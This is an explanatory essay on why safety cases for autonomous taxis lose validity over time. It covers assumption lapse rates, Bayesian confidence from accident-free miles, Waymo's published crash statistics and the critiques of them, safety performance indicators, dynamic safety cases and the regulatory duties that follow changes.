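Slow rates of expiry add up. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent assumptions, each of which lapses at a constant rate of 5% a year. The probability that all ten still hold after *t* years is

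e^(−10 × 0.05 × *t*) = e^(−0.5*t*).

The probability that every assumption still holds is about 61% after one year and 8% after five. The first lapse comes after two years on average. Each assumption would last 20 years on average, so an engineer who considers them one at a time may think the case will stay valid for decades.

The rates at which assumptions lapse add up, so the fastest one matters most. If nine of the assumptions never lapsed and the tenth was that the taxis run the software version that engineers tested, a company that releases software every fortnight would have to revisit its case every fortnight. If the assumptions are dependent, so that a single event such as a move to a new city ends several at once, the first lapse tends to come later but leaves more of the case to repair.

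The 5% is only an illustration, and a lapse need not be dangerous. An average answer time of 11 seconds instead of 10 would probably hurt nobody. The fourth premise, that mixed systems have less durable safety cases, depends on how many assumptions a case has and how fast they lapse. A conventional system with ten assumptions that each lapsed at 0.5% a year would go 20 years on average before the first lapse. The taxi service's case seems likely to have more assumptions than a conventional system's, and they seem likely to lapse faster.

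### Confidence from accident-free use

As time passes, each trip without an accident also adds a little evidence for the company's safety case. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how strongly this evidence supports the case. In Bayesian inference, assessors start with a degree of confidence and revise it as evidence arrives. This version is conservative because, wherever the assessors have not stated a belief, it uses the least favourable one consistent with those they have stated.

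In an example from Bishop and colleagues, assessors are 80% confident that a system has an accident on at most one use in 100,000. They have no opinion about how bad the system is if that claim is false. If it is false, the worst possibility before the first use is an accident every time, so the upper bound on the risk of an accident on the first use is about 1 in 5.

After 1,000 uses without an accident, nobody can still believe that the accident rate is one in a hundred or higher. A rate of one in 50,000 would fit the record, but the risk would then be small. The least favourable rate is about one in 900, which is high enough to matter and low enough that a system could plausibly have survived 1,000 uses.

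In symbols, let *c* be the claimed rate and *q* the rate if the claim is false. After *n* uses without an accident, the expected risk of the next use is

[0.8 × *c*(1 − *c*)^*n* + 0.2 × *q*(1 − *q*)^*n*] / [0.8 × (1 − *c*)^*n* + 0.2 × (1 − *q*)^*n*].

The assessor tries every possible *q* and keeps the highest result. With *c* at one in 100,000, the bound falls as follows:

| Uses without an accident | Bound on the risk of the next use |
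|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 |

So it takes about 1,000 accident-free uses to justify a bound of one in 10,000, which is still ten times worse than the original claim. The bound approaches one in 100,000 but never reaches it.

The same arithmetic works for rarer accidents. Suppose the taxi company's assessors are 80% confident that at most one trip in 10 million ends in a serious injury. They then need about 100,000 trips without a serious injury to support a bound of one in a million. The 200 taxis would complete those trips in 25 days if each made 20 a day. Testing alone would take about 3 million such trips to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Much of the conclusion therefore depends on the assessors' original judgment.

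### When the count starts again

Those 25 days count only if the system and its operating conditions stay the same throughout. Suppose the company releases new software every fortnight and a strict assessor restarts the count from zero each time. No version then completes more than 56,000 trips, so the bound never gets better than about one in 620,000, however many years the service runs without a serious injury.

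A lenient assessor would carry all the old trips over to the new version, which assumes that no release makes the taxis more dangerous. That may be true of nearly every release, but the one that sent Waymo's cars past school buses also looked like an improvement. If engineers are 99% confident that each of a year's 26 releases didn't make the taxis more dangerous, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 77% confident that none of the 26 did.

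Expansion has a similar effect. A bigger fleet in more cities collects miles faster, but the new miles come from different streets, and the old miles say less about them. Insurers have to put a number on this, because they must name a price before a company has driven a mile in a new city. In the usual method, credibility theory, the insurer averages a city's own record with the record of all cities together. The weight on the city's own record is

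*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*),

where *w* is the amount of driving in the city. *K* is large if most of the variation in the data is chance, and small if cities really differ.

Jang applied a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four American cities, and treated every software release as a possible jump in risk. The weight on a city's own record ranged from 0.12 to 0.46. If a city had 2 crashes per million miles and the average over all cities was 5, the insurer should expect 4.64 in that city with a weight of 0.12, or 3.62 with a weight of 0.46.

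A low weight can mean that a city has too little driving, or that cities are so alike that the average is a good guide, which would be good news for expansion. Four cities are too few to be sure which explanation is right. With a standard starting assumption about how much risk varies, Jang's predictions for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude, so Jang chose a narrower assumption. The precision of the published forecasts comes partly from that choice.

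Companies are preparing to carry passengers in driverless cars in London, and most of their safety evidence comes from the United States. The London Assembly Transport Committee says it is not convinced that this evidence applies to London's complex road network (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

### The record of the largest fleet

Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Someone could object that these calculations are therefore irrelevant, because hospitals and police would have noticed by now if the service were dangerous.

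Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers on ordinary streets in the same parts of five metropolitan areas, 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed analysis of the first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and none of 11 types of crash was significantly more common than for human drivers.

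Outside confirmation comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, which studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. During those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers often didn't report real crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes of driverless and supervised cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, settling disagreements by discussion. They judged that about 22% would have been reported. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

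| Source | Driverless miles | Kind of crash | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Injury, between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87–99% |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Reportable to police | 68% | 60–76% |

Kusano and colleagues published one of the intervals. The other three are calculated from the number of crashes (about 183 with any injury, 3 with serious injuries and 64 reportable to police), assuming that crashes are independent and the human crash rates are exact. They account only for chance, not for mistakes in the comparison.

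The gap between 68% and 82% mostly reflects what each study counted. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that injury crashes alone were 81% rarer, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The study's results varied more by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. But Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles in Austin, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance.

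The record has also been stable over time. An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, which seems to end in December 2025, showed the same 82% reduction in injury crashes. By subtraction, the reduction over the next 100 million miles was also about 82%, although Waymo released new software and expanded during those months. So the broad claim that the service injures fewer people per mile than human drivers has stayed valid longer than many of the narrower claims in a safety case. During the same months, NHTSA and Waymo disagreed about whether the cars stopped reliably for school buses.

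### Criticisms and replies

Koopman (2025) doubts that such records show acceptable safety and gives three reasons in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Every software update and every change in the surroundings may invalidate past experience, the rate for human drivers varies with many factors, and companies have an incentive to pick favourable figures.

Waymo defends pooling miles across software releases on the grounds that recent miles make up most of the total and that researchers routinely pool different versions of a technology, as when studies of automatic emergency braking combine several manufacturers. Splitting the miles by release would also leave too few crashes to compare. This is a fair defence of the average, but it means the record can't establish how safe any one release is. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's fleet covers about 7.8 million miles in a fortnight. A release that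 made serious crashes ten times as frequent would have about a 42% chance of getting through that fortnight without one. It would still have only about half the human rate of serious crashes, so Waymo's present margin leaves room for a fairly bad release.

Critics also object that the cars get remote help, so the record doesn't show what the software can do by itself. Waymo answers that remote assistance has always been part of the design and that an outside auditor has examined it. The objection has little force against a safety case for the whole service, because people and software produced the record together. It does matter if the company changes the ratio of remote assistants to cars. Two hundred million miles with one assistant for about every 40 cars are weaker evidence about a service that has one for every 400. Outsiders can't use the federal crash reports to study the effect of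 remote assistance because, as Teoh and colleagues note, the reports have a single code for remote driving and remote assistance.

The choice of which human drivers to compare against matters more. Waymo uses the average across all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It adjusts for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. It also raises the human crash rate, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

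Waymo says no suitable public data exist for comparing its cars with taxi drivers or sober drivers. A New York report that used the city's for-hire drivers as the baseline concluded that robotaxis might cause more deaths and serious injuries, but Miller (2026) rejects that claim as plainly wrong. To match Waymo's overall rate, a group of drivers would need about 5.6 times fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver. Careful drivers in new cars may come closer to Waymo's rate than average drivers do, but Jang cites an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which injury claims were 90% rarer even when the baseline was recent car models.

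Another doubt is that Waymo's cars often travel empty, so fewer people are inside to be hurt. Waymo points out that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags inflate have fallen by as much as crashes with injuries. The injury measure also counts people hurt outside the car.

Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare death rates, because deaths are so rare. If human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have about 2.7 in 271 million. A service exactly as safe as they are would have a 7% chance of having none, so even a perfect record would fall just short of the usual standard of 95% confidence. Serious injuries are the best available substitute. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report says so, and it marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report before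 publication, so the newest figures may miss some serious crashes.

Finally, some harm doesn't appear in crash records. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls lower rates of severe harm a starting point and mentions cars that block fire engines. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers leave out such vehicles. If a Waymo taxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, neither Waymo's figures nor the human ones would include the taxi.

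The record is strong evidence that Waymo's service, as it ran until mid-2026 on those streets, injured far fewer people per mile than average drivers. It provides very little evidence about the imaginary company with 200 taxis, or about Waymo's real competitors, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes that all driverless operators have, but it can't show how often they crash.

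Waymo uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a new release is safe enough, then checks that judgment against crash data, which arrive late. Scanlon, who has co-written many of Waymo's studies, describes a natural pause after deployment while miles accumulate and public databases catch up. The IIHS study, published in July 2026, used data only to the end of 2024, and more than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles were driven after that.

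### Safety performance indicators

A company can test the premises of its safety case while the service is running, without waiting for crash statistics. UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, introduced safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. An SPI is a measurement taken in operation and compared with a threshold to test a particular claim in the safety case. For example, the share of calls that assistants answer within ten seconds is an SPI because the safety case contains a claim about it, while the average time that passengers wait for a taxi is an ordinary business figure.

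Which problems an SPI can detect depends on how it is defined. Suppose the threshold is that 90% of each day's calls are answered in time. If 30 of a day's 400 calls arrived in one half-hour and all waited too long, but the rest were answered in time, the day's result would be 92.5% and nobody would get a warning. If the company calculated the same share every five minutes, it would notice the delays almost at once.

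Lagging SPIs count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading SPIs count things that tend to come before harm, such as uncertain detections or slow answers. They give earlier warnings and far more data, but they are useful only if they rise before accidents do.

An SPI can also automatically change the stated confidence in a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for a system that recognises roadworks. A neural network had to find traffic cones in a driving simulator. In earlier tests it had found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The researchers converted this result into values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and added some uncertainty because the test data might be poor.

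During the simulated drive, a monitor checked each camera frame and counted it as a violation if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the monitor calculated its own opinion, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Ten frames with no violations gave a belief of 0.83 (10/12) that all was well, and the rest was uncertainty. Three violations gave a belief of 0.58 and a disbelief of 0.25.

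With ordinary statistics, seven good frames and three bad ones would lower the estimate only from 95.6% to 95.5%, if each frame counted as much as one cone in the earlier tests. Herd and Heinemann therefore added a penalty for violations, which immediately moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief. Good frames build belief slowly. In the simulation, confidence dropped when the network missed several cones, perhaps because some hid others, and then slowly recovered. In a shorter night scene, some uncertainty remained because the monitor had not gathered enough evidence.

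The result is useful as an alarm, but it isn't the probability that the claim is true, because the penalty deliberately departs from the rules of probability. The threshold is a bigger problem, because a network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation. Confidence in it would keep rising even though it was far worse than the tests had shown. The monitor could also count missed cones only because the simulator supplied the position of every cone, which a car on a real road doesn't have. The company could compare the camera with the laser sensor, or with what other cars recorded at the same place, but those comparisons wouldn't reveal anything that both sources missed.

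Herd and Heinemann mention that monitoring takes computing power and that its thresholds take work to tune. False alarms add more work. If a company has 100 SPIs, checks each once a day, and each check has a 1% chance of giving a false warning, somebody has to investigate one false warning a day on average. Herd and Heinemann suggest reacting only when a drop in confidence persists. This reduces false alarms but delays the response to real problems.

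### Rebuilding the argument after a change

When an SPI or a software release puts a claim in doubt, somebody has to work out which other claims depend on it. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite a survey which found that people still do most of this work by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and that analyses of a change tend to be too pessimistic, so engineers redo work that was still valid. If each fortnightly release reopened 40 of the taxi company's claims and each claim took half a day to check, the checking would occupy two people full-time.

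Safety cases updated during operation are often called dynamic safety cases. Abeywickrama and colleagues link theirs to formal verification. Their example is a wheeled robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. Above one dose rate it must slow down, and above a higher one it must stop and wait for recovery. They modelled the robot mathematically and used software to check every behaviour the model allows. When the required properties or the results of the check change, another program redraws the matching part of the safety case.

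They also propose labelling each claim with the assumptions to watch while the robot is working and the cost of producing its evidence again. A violated assumption would reopen the claim. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then start with those that matter most to safety or are cheapest to renew.

Only the part that deals with design has been built so far. In that part, one of the two verification tools updates the safety case automatically, but engineers have to link the other's results by hand. The automatic updates keep the safety case consistent with the model, not with the robot itself. If the wheels have worn and the robot takes longer to stop, the program will still produce an argument about a robot with new wheels.

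This approach suits the taxi company's brake controller, because the company can now repeat the controller's proof with little effort after each change. It helps much less with the claim that pedestrians behave as they did last year, because that claim has no proof to rerun.

### Assumptions that nobody monitors

The harm from a lapsed assumption depends on how long it goes unnoticed. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), which is about the security of AI agents, uses the term "invalidation latency" for roughly the delay between an assumption becoming false and the withdrawal of the conclusions that depend on it. Dykstra recommends that organisations record their assumptions, make someone responsible for each, and keep a register of what they still don't know.

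If the ten assumptions each lapse at 5% a year, and the company checks them all once a year and repairs whatever has lapsed, at least one is false about 21% of the time. If it checks them monthly, this falls to about 2%. A single assumption that nobody ever checks has a 39% chance of being false after ten years.

Some assumptions are hard to monitor because the company would have to measure something its cars don't directly record, such as how people cross the street when no taxi is near. Others are missing from the list because nobody realised that the case depended on them, so no SPI was designed to test them. Herd and Heinemann describe earlier work on "meta-SPIs", which monitor whether the SPIs themselves are good enough. A simple one would be the share of incidents that happened without any warning from an SPI. If 8 of the last 20 incidents happened without a warning, the company's list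 of assumptions is probably missing something, and those 8 incidents are the place to look for it.

### Legal duties after a change

Regulators could deal with safety cases that expire by approving a system for a short time, requiring a new review after certain changes, or requiring the company to monitor for problems. Most existing rules use the last two.

California requires a new review, through a permit modification, after any of seven listed kinds of change. American federal law does not require companies to get a safety case approved. It does require them to report crashes but, as Teoh and colleagues point out, not the miles they drive. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes, so a fall in reports after that date doesn't necessarily mean that the cars got safer.

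Under the European Union's 2018 regulation on approving types of vehicle, a manufacturer must tell the approval authority about any change to the details on record, and the authority decides whether the change needs new tests. United Nations Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a managed process for software updates and to check whether each update affects anything an authority has approved. The UN's new rules for fully autonomous driving also require companies to keep monitoring performance after deployment.

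Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for an authorised company to be responsible for keeping its vehicles up to the standard on which the authorisation depends, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Passenger services need a separate government permit, and in London the permit also requires the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee complains that this is the authority's only opportunity to influence the decision, and wants it to have the power to license the services itself. If a permit ran for five years and the service depended on the ten assumptions above when the authority consented, there would be an 8% chance that all ten still held when the permit expired.

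Duties triggered by a change to the vehicle or the permit work best for changes the company makes on purpose, such as a new release or a new district. A company would not apply for a permit modification because pedestrians had got used to stepping out in front of its taxis. A duty to monitor can cover this kind of change, but only if the company has thought to measure it.
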